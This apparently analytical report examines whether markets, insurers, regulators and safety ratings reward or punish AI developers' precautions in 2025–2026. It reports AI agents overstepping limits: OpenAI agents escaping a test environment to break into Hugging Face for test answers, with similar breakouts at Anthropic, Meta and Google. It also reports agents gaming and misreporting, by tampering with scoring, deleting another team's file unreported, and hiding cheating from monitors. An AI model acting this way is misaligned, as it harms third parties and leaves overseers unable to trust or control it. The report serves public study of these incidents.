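The appeals court's reasoning shows how a precaution can look like unreliability to a buyer. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security functions. Anthropic regards its limits as protection for people whom the military might watch or attack, but a military customer can't depend on a supplier that might refuse an order. CNAS had suggested that governments could use their buying power to demand safe AI. In this case, the government instead used it against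 a developer's restrictions.

The direct loss was small. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, about 1% of what the company earned in the third quarter of 2026. Losing defense contractors as customers would be more serious, because many large companies do some defense work. Anthropic's prospectus warned that it could lose revenue and customers because of the government's actions (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). But such warnings aren't forecasts, and the company also told investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

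Ramp's data suggest that other customers didn't mind the designation much. It came in February, and business adoption of Anthropic accelerated sharply in early 2026. Its models were improving so fast that the growth doesn't show whether the dispute did any harm, but it can't have done much. The more lasting effect may be on defense work. If the Washington ruling stands, developers with strict limits on use will risk exclusion from that market, unlike those with looser limits.

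### Making hidden care visible

Buyers might reward precautions more if they could see them. Software suppliers already show business customers outside audits, most often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls over security, availability and privacy. Because these controls protect the customer, the report is good evidence of reliability but little evidence of whether the product harms other people. ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, also calls for organizations to assess effects on individuals and society, but auditors certify only that a company has a process for doing this, not that its models are safe.

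Insurance could give business customers a financial reason to choose safer AI models. Suppose an insurer covers a company's AI agents for up to $2 million and expects a 3% yearly chance of a full claim with one model and 1% with another. The fair premiums are $60,000 and $20,000, so the safer model saves the company $40,000 a year, even if the company knows nothing about how the developer tested it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which started in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. Other insurers have become wary of covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI.

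Insurance premiums reflect only the losses that insurers have to pay. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital won't usually have a claim against the model's other customers, so their premiums won't depend on how well the developer guards against criminals. The developer's own premiums might, if courts held it responsible for such attacks. Even then, an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has no reason to distinguish a $100 million disaster from a $100 billion one. CNAS therefore recommends combining insurance with clearer liability laws and more disclosure by developers, so that customers and investors have something to respond to.

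Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make the company sound as much like a normal business as possible. That reading doesn't suggest that Anthropic expects investors to reward caution.

Procurement is the channel of influence with the best recent record. More than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest American banks, helped Anthropic design its replacement for the 30-day rule. These buyers had enough influence to change a frontier developer's policy in twelve weeks. They used it mainly to keep control of their data, because their regulators and clients hold them responsible for that. If bank regulators also asked how suppliers prevent their models from helping criminals, the same security chiefs would have to ask every developer they buy from.

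## What incidents have cost the companies responsible

Carelessness is profitable only if most of the harm falls on someone else. A developer whose model causes harm may have to pay fines, damages and repair costs. It may also suffer a reputational penalty, the loss from others trading with it less or on worse terms. Economists have measured reputational penalties for accounting fraud, pollution and breaches of financial rules, and found that their size depends heavily on whether the victims did business with the company.

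### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Accounting fraud hurts investors, lenders and others who deal with the company. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined the 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when news of the misstatements came out.

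For a company worth $1 billion, that would be a loss of $380 million. By the study's breakdown, about $93 million of it corrects a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and about $33 million reflects the fines and settlements investors expect. The remaining $253 million or so, more than seven and a half times the legal part, is the reputational penalty, which reflects investors' expectation that customers, suppliers and lenders will be warier of a company that has lied.

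Such studies calculate the reputational penalty by subtracting the other parts of the loss from the total, so any error in those parts carries over into the penalty. The figures also cover only companies that the authorities caught. In an average year, enforcement reached about 0.3% of listed companies, and nobody knows how many others were cheating.

Pollution mostly hurts people who have no dealings with the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shareholders lose little or nothing beyond the amount of the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69% at the first report of an allegation. Share prices tended to fall more in cases that led to larger fines, but the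 size of the fall was not linked to any particular type of harm. Legal penalties could not explain about a fifth of the loss, but that portion was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the work with newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty.

The cleanest comparison of fines with reputational losses comes from Britain, where for some years regulators announced the offense and the fine together, only once a case was over, so investors learned everything at once. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 cases and kept about 40 after removing unlisted companies, leaks and days with other company news. The reputational loss was on average nearly nine times the fine, but it appeared only when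 the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. Share prices didn't react when the victims were outsiders, as in money laundering cases.

Customers have a reason to leave a bank if they learn that it cheated other customers. If they learn that it laundered money for criminals, they may disapprove but can expect the same service as before. On the economics site VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders, because nobody else will penalize the company.

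In AI, a model that leaks a customer's files resembles the fraud cases because the victim is a customer, while a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital resembles pollution because the victim is an outsider. Agents are harder to classify. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the stranger is the victim, but customers also learn that the agent may ignore its instructions while working for them.

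### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the peak of the attack to July 11–13 and the first related activity to May. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

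OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It brought in outside reviewers, including METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Redwood concluded that the agents were trying to get a high score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. OpenAI also built monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams to worrying activity within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

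METR proposed that AI companies log every such incident and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving, at all the major AI companies. Nolan credits the run of incidents with prompting *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI companies' employees, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed within hours.

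State officials put pressure only on OpenAI. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a letter in which 15 states demanded an explanation from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it met their conditions (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Alabama subpoenaed the company later that month.

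California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and calls it a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". In his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

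The demand for profits may be the weaker part of the case. A failed test earns nothing directly, so a court would have to decide how much of OpenAI's income depends on testing its models this way. Public nuisance cases can also be very slow. Californian cities and counties sued paint companies over lead paint in 2000 and did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. If Bonta's case took even five years, OpenAI could well be a much larger company by the time it paid.

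A court order about testing could matter more, because it would affect how quickly OpenAI can develop models. Bonta also has some leverage outside court. He was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure in 2025, and the agreement he signed committed the company to security measures, including an internal committee that reviews each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

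California's newer AI safety law seems to have been less useful to him. It took effect in January 2026 and caps fines at $1 million per violation. It generally treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's customers afterwards

The share of American firms on Ramp's platform that paid OpenAI didn't fall after the attack. The figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and from Kharazian. Those for September, and xAI's for June, were calculated from the monthly changes.

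| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Events at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 3.1% | |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 4.0% | General release of GPT-5.6; attack on Hugging Face |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | | Letter from 15 states; Alabama's subpoena |
| September | 40.6% | 43.7% | 4.1% | Release of GPT-6 Astra |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 6.3% | |

OpenAI's share rose by 0.09 points in August. If one in fifty of its customers had left that month because of the attack, its share would have dropped by about 0.8 points. New customers could have offset some departures, but probably not a large number.

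Buyers also didn't avoid OpenAI's agent tools, the product closest to the one that had misbehaved. In VentureBeat's August survey, 52 of the 75 organizations using those tools (69%) had made OpenAI their main platform for running agents. Only 17 of the 45 organizations using Anthropic's equivalent had done the same. These are small groups of volunteers, and companies rarely rebuild their systems within a month, so the survey can't rule out a slower effect.

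In the race model by Han and colleagues, a player caught acting unsafely earns nothing for that round. OpenAI was caught very publicly, but most of its business customers seem to have kept paying. The studies of pollution would predict this, since the victim was another company.

The rise in OpenAI's share between June and October doesn't prove that the attack cost the company nothing, because OpenAI released two strong models in the same period. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, in the middle of the attack, before the public knew about it. By the end of July its top version, Sol, accounted for 23% of what businesses in Ramp's token data spent on OpenAI's models. About three quarters of the rise came in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The share might have risen faster without the attack.

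Anthropic's troubles may also have helped OpenAI. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Kharazian linked OpenAI's third-quarter growth to its new products, which developers liked, and thought the price of Anthropic's Fable and its 30-day data rule had held Anthropic back. Even so, Anthropic's share rose more than twice as much as OpenAI's between June and October, and its lead grew from 2.9 points to 4.2. Some of that increase could be a delayed effect of the attack, but better products would explain it equally well.

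OpenAI's clearest loss was time. Parrack estimates the delay at weeks to months, longer than most of the precautions discussed earlier would have taken. OpenAI's own staff had to find out what went wrong, and they would have had to do so even if no customer or regulator had noticed. Any developer that can't control its agents faces this kind of delay, which makes it a more dependable deterrent than damage to reputation. But it doesn't discourage carelessness about misuse, because a developer can go on training a model that helps criminals.

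### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's spokesperson said that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. The companies' own disclosures support that. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they kept treating the systems as simulated despite evidence to the contrary. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that a Meta model also got into another company's systems, and The Indian Express reported a similar case at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

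Within about two months of the attack, all the leading developers had a similar incident to explain, so a customer alarmed by OpenAI's agents had no obviously safer supplier among them. That is probably one reason so few left, since reputational penalties depend on buyers being able to tell companies apart.

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its incidents, longer than OpenAI's two-week pause, though it is unclear how much training each company stopped. Anthropic's incidents attracted less attention than OpenAI's, and no state has sued it over them. If Anthropic did lose more time, it did so by choice. A careful company may respond to a small incident with a long review while a careless one fixes only the immediate fault, so incidents can slow the careful company more.

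### Grok's scandals

xAI's Grok tests the effect of scandal on a developer with a reputation for light precautions. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X, the social network that xAI had acquired. xAI deleted the posts and apologized. Less than a week after the scandal broke, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same amount that it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

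A more serious scandal began around the end of 2025, when people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women, and in some cases children, from their photographs. Most of the victims had not used Grok themselves. The scandal did not deter investors, and in early January 2026, when it was already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The share of Ramp's firms that pay xAI later roughly doubled, from about 3% in June to 6.3% in October.

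Governments had more effect than customers or investors. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of each other in January, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. In the week the British and Californian investigations began, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after the company made commitments to them. Countries can block a product without first winning a lawsuit, and xAI changed this one feature quickly, but it doesn't seem to have become more cautious in general.

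### Harm to OpenAI's own users

According to the studies of fraud, companies should suffer most when they hurt their own customers, and OpenAI faces many accusations of that kind. At least eight states had sued it by November, claiming that ChatGPT harms children and has given dangerous medical advice, fed people's paranoia or coached them to kill themselves or others. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that Florida's attorney general accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

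ChatGPT's share of web visits still rose between May and October. Most users probably don't see themselves in these cases. Someone who uses a chatbot for everyday tasks is no more likely to leave because it gave another user terrible advice than because it hurt somebody who never used it. Whether customers leave seems to depend on whether they think the same thing could happen to them, rather than simply on whether the victim was a customer.

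The strongest customer reaction of 2026 was to a precaution, Anthropic's 30-day data rule. Banks and law firms objected because the rule affected their own data, and they got it changed in twelve weeks.

### Share prices

The standard way to measure a reputational penalty is an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with the price that the wider market's movement would predict. There is little to study for frontier developers, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange when their agents' attacks became public. Google and Meta were listed, but their share prices depend mostly on advertising, so even a costly incident in an AI test might not stand out from ordinary daily price changes.

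Two well-known falls in Alphabet's shares involved mistakes by its chatbots. The first followed Bard's wrong answer about a telescope in February 2023. The second came a year later, after Gemini produced historically absurd pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Alphabet lost roughly $90 billion in market value on the day Google's chief AI executive discussed relaunching the image feature. Neither mistake put anyone in danger. Investors seem to have worried about the reliability of Google's AI products and its ability to compete. Two incidents at one company can't support a general estimate, but they don't suggest that investors are pricing in harm to outsiders.

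xAI's parent company gives a similar impression. Its shares fell after the Democrats won the November midterms, which Kharazian attributes to Elon Musk's closeness to the Trump administration. Political risk evidently moved the price. Whether Grok's record of scandals did is much harder to say.

### Why Cruise lost its business

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, shows that a single incident can end a business. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

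California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, 22 days after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

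The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 as a criminal fine, and a little over $100,000 to a California commission. The accident may not have been the only cause of Cruise's end, because General Motors also cited growing competition and the time and money the business would need. But General Motors had been planning a rapid expansion just before the accident, so it probably wouldn't have given up so soon otherwise.

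The victim was an outsider, so the research on pollution would predict little reputational penalty, and customers' reactions did not stop Cruise. Cruise needed a permit to operate, and the state could revoke it before any court had ruled on the accident. OpenAI needs no such permit, so it can keep working unless a judge orders otherwise. California took nearly four months to sue OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face became public.

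The public could also picture the person Cruise had hurt, a woman trapped under a car. Hugging Face is a company, and whatever it lost was much less vivid. Neither difference is much evidence of which company had been more careless.

Concealment may have mattered most. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. A human driver had started the accident, but the dispute over what Cruise had told regulators made it a reason to distrust the company. OpenAI disclosed its own incident and published a technical report on it, but Bonta alleges that its general promises about safety were deceptive. If he can prove that, the case will look more like Cruise's.

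Waymo, Cruise's more trusted robotaxi rival, kept its permits and went on expanding with less competition. California could punish Cruise without stopping all driverless taxis because each company held its own permits and only Cruise had filed the false report.

### When an incident hurts the careless company

An incident is most likely to set back only the careless developer when investigators can trace it to a choice that competitors didn't make. A regulator then has a reason to act against one company, and customers can switch to a competitor. Neither clearly applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because agents were also escaping from tests at companies with better reputations. The deception that Bonta alleges would be specific to OpenAI, which is probably why his case depends on it as well as on the attack.

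When an incident looks like a problem with the technology, it burdens every developer. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for ways to slow the whole frontier, and Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some training. Suppose one developer's carelessness leads to new rules that cost five developers $100 million each. The careless one pays only a fifth of the total, and its position relative to the other four doesn't change. The rules would favor careful companies only if those companies already met the requirements and so had to spend less.

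Fines could make careless developers pay for harm to outsiders, but they would have to be large. If skipping a precaution saves a developer $20 million a year but creates a 5% yearly chance of doing $1 billion of damage to strangers, the expected damage is $50 million a year, so the precaution is worth taking. The developer has a financial reason to take it only if it expects to pay at least $400 million when the damage happens, or $800 million if investigators trace only half of such incidents to their source. California's $1 million cap on fines is hundreds of times too low in this example, though private lawsuits could add much more.

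The US government came closest to a permit system in June 2026, when it held back GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it seems to have reacted to what those models could do, not to how their developers had behaved. The delays affected the two companies with the strongest models, while xAI, six months after the scandal over its images, was free to release Grok 4.5.

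## Whether the more careful companies rank higher or lower

At the end of 2026, the companies with the worst safety ratings are mostly behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best safety ratings and the strongest models, and they receive most of what businesses spend on AI. This is strong evidence against the claim that the least cautious company wins. It is much weaker evidence that caution helps a company win, because the same three companies also have the most compute.

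### What the ratings measure

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest rating. It was published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities). Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. These grades make Anthropic the most careful of the nine, but not careful in absolute terms. One reviewer called its plan for the largest risks "sensible but entirely inadequate".

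The index relies mainly on what companies make public. Companies rarely reveal how well they protect their models from theft, for example, so the index doesn't grade that. The institute can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume they are true. It also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the attack on Hugging Face.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. A framework that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%. The scores assess only the written frameworks,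 so they don't show whether companies follow them.

The security company Gray Swan tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios and counts actions such as tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report doing so.

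OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, even though Google's Gemini 4 Neon had one of the lower ones. The test is therefore a better guide to particular models than to companies. Anthropic's results also vary, with its older Claude Opus 5 cheating in 14.1% of runs. The estimates are imprecise too. Claude Opus 5.5 tied with Fable 5.2, but its likely range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

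Cheating is mostly a reliability problem, and customers already pay for reliability, so the tracker's tests of misuse safeguards come closer to measuring a company's care for people who aren't its customers. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. But the order depends on the test, as Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads.

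Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself and has an independence policy. Cheating is also hard to count. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, which tests AI for the British government, calls its cheating figures lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the agents' records can miss some instances. A model that hides its cheating well might therefore appear to cheat less than one that hides it badly.

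### Care, capability and revenue compared

Comparable revenue figures don't exist for all these developers, so the last column of the table uses Menlo Ventures' estimates of their shares of business spending on API access. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute score, July 2026 | Cheating rate, Gray Swan | Capability, late 2026 | Share of API spending |
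|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Roughly level with OpenAI at the top | 55% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Roughly level with Anthropic at the top | 31% |
| Google | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | Third | 9% |
| Meta | 1.32 | No figure | Below Google | Part of the remaining 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | Below Google | Part of the remaining 5% |
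| Moonshot | Not rated | Between 16.6% and 44.1% | About three months behind | Part of the remaining 5% |

The three rankings broadly agree. Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two on every measure, Google is third, and the others are well behind. Anthropic ranks higher on the index, while OpenAI does better on the cheating test and has far more consumers.

Of the five American companies, the two that rank highest on care also rank highest on capability, and the same company is third on both. Chance alone would produce this match only one time in thirty, so it probably isn't luck. But five companies are too few to separate the effect of care from the effect of compute when both favor the same companies.

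Moonshot is the most awkward case. It is only about three months behind the leaders, although its model is among the open-weight ones that cheated far more often than the leaders' best models. Moonshot put more pressure on American companies in July 2026 than any other developer, but the index doesn't cover it, so it has no overall rating for care. Still, it trails the leaders, and what it can learn from them is a simpler explanation for how closely it follows.

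### Reasons to distrust the match

The index excludes companies that have already lost out to competitors. The institute chose companies partly from Arena, a leaderboard of model capability, and added others to represent different regions. If caution had ruined several start-ups since 2022, they wouldn't appear in the index, and the survivors' ratings could be the same as they are now.

SaferAI's list is a little wider, and its lowest scorer, Cohere, is far from the frontier. That doesn't show that carelessness held Cohere back, because a company with weaker models has less reason to plan for catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the frameworks of Cohere and Nvidia emphasize the risks of particular uses instead of focusing only on catastrophes.

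Raters also reward disclosure, and rich companies can more easily afford to write long reports and answer questionnaires. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and answering it is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, which may explain some of its fall from fourth place to seventh. But reviewers also criticized it for something unrelated to disclosure, Grok's sexualized images of minors.

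Leaving out the information-sharing grades, to check the effect of disclosure, doesn't change the order. The letter grades in the other five areas average 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google, 1.0 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI. Those areas also depend partly on company documents, but Gray Swan's cheating test doesn't, and it puts the same three companies ahead of xAI.

Openness can also expose a company to criticism that a more secretive one might avoid. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers criticized it for that.

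Leaders may also be careful because they are ahead. Armstrong's race model predicts this, since a team with a long lead can take more precautions. Companies with more money can also hire more testers. Anthropic's history is some evidence against this explanation. The institute's first index, in 2024, ranked it top with a C, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Anthropic was then much smaller than OpenAI and Google, so its relative caution came before its lead. But Anthropic is only one company, and Google was rich long before anyone rated its AI safety, so Google's history can't show whether its caution or its lead came first.

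Meta and xAI provide a rough test of what happens when a company becomes more or less careful, though two cases can't establish a general rule. Meta's rating rose as its expensive return to the frontier brought results, which fits the idea that money buys both care and capability. xAI's rating fell, yet the share of firms in Ramp's data that pay it doubled between June and October, so a worse rating needn't stop a company from growing.

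Companies' statements about their own care deserve the most suspicion. The reviewers found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match those companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission, but Anthropic too has an incentive to flatter itself, because a reputation for caution helps it recruit. The reviewers criticized its military work. They also noted that no independent auditor had checked its safety evaluations, so its high rating for care relies partly on its own claims. The outside tests support placing it among the most careful developers, but not clearly first.

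### Whether the differences last

The argument that carelessness wins holds only if companies' differences in risk acceptance last long enough to matter. The table compares the 2026 scores with those in the July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. It includes only the companies that appear in all three.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
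|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The differences in score seem to last, at least between the top three and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the top three places since the first edition in 2024, and the gap between Anthropic and xAI grew from 1.4 points to 2.0 in a year. Scores lower down are less reliable. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved, which is hard to explain by changes in its conduct. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two companies probably means little.

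The premise that some developers are more careful than others therefore looks broadly right. That makes the rest of the argument harder to defend, because the less careful companies have had at least two years to benefit from their lighter precautions, and none has taken the lead.

The average was also about the same in July 2026 as a year earlier, but companies as a group may still have become less careful, because the index may be poor at detecting weaker promises. Its reviewers raised Anthropic's grade for its safety framework from C in July 2025 to C+ in December and B- in July 2026, even though Anthropic had dropped the framework's strictest commitment in between. The reviewers criticized that change but gave credit for detailed definitions, a named safety officer and outside reviews.

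### How companies rewrote their promises

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It also turned some future requirements, including a very high level of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it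 might fall behind, which it considers bad for safety. Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets out regular risk reports with outside reviewers and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. So the revision weakened a promise about the future more than any existing precaution. The change still matters because a pause by Anthropic would have been most valuable when a rival was racing ahead.

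The index's reviewers said Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

A clause that lets a company drop a precaution when a rival does can either spread carelessness or discourage it. Suppose five developers each hold back dangerous models until their filters are ready, but reserve the right to stop doing so if another one does. If one releases early, the other four may follow, so a single careless company can remove the precaution everywhere. But that company also gains less from releasing early, because its rivals no longer wait. Similarly, shops that promise to match any competitor's price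 can keep prices high, because a price cut no longer wins many customers.

Which effect is stronger depends on whether the less careful company ever took the precaution. The clause may deter a careful developer from dropping a precaution, since it would lose its advantage as soon as the others reacted, but it can't deter one that never took the precaution. The second case seems closer to reality, with xAI near the bottom of the ratings and Chinese developers a few months behind. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken everyone's standards over time.

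### The same companies, with weaker promises

The revisions fit adaptation, where companies change their own behavior, much better than selection, where careless companies replace careful ones. Four of the leading American developers made their promises weaker or more conditional at roughly the same time. Under selection, Anthropic should have lost ground to xAI, but it grew from a small company into one of the two leaders while holding the best safety rating throughout.

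Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use, while xAI and Mistral were already seeking defense contracts. Competition may not be the only reason, because governments also wanted the technology and offered money for it. Anthropic kept two limits, though, and lost the Pentagon's business because of them.

Some of the revisions may have corrected rules that didn't work. Companies wrote their first frameworks before they had much experience of dangerous models, and a threshold that sounded sensible in 2023 could be impossible to measure in 2026. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell such corrections from weaker standards when companies don't publish their reasons. Anthropic did give a public reason, which was competition. This admission conflicts with the company's reputation for caution, which makes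 it more believable. But competition is also a convenient excuse, and outsiders can't know whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge if its rivals had been further behind.

Weaker promises don't prove that companies act less carefully. OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 are the best evidence that conduct changed too. Anthropic, however, acted more carefully when it began holding back Mythos in the same month that it gave up its pledge to pause.

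### Moves toward slowing down in 2026

Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, within days of each other, the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. These offers were also conditional. Each depended on several companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

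Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that the capabilities race had become "more extreme" and that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His judgment covered the first half of the year, since the index's evidence ended in early June.

The companies took more precautions after the summer's incidents. In an essay that fall, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators without waiting for its rivals. In November it adopted the training delay and the 14-day wait before any competitor had adopted either. These steps delayed it little, but they show that a developer in a close race can add precautions on its own.

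The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the first step that covered both the most and the least careful American developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, and promised four layers of safety controls and audits. It is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before from moving faster, and the race doesn't slow.

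In that model, audits can still reduce the danger by making companies put more effort into safety, but even a large effort doesn't replace a limit on speed. If every company had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75% to about 54%.

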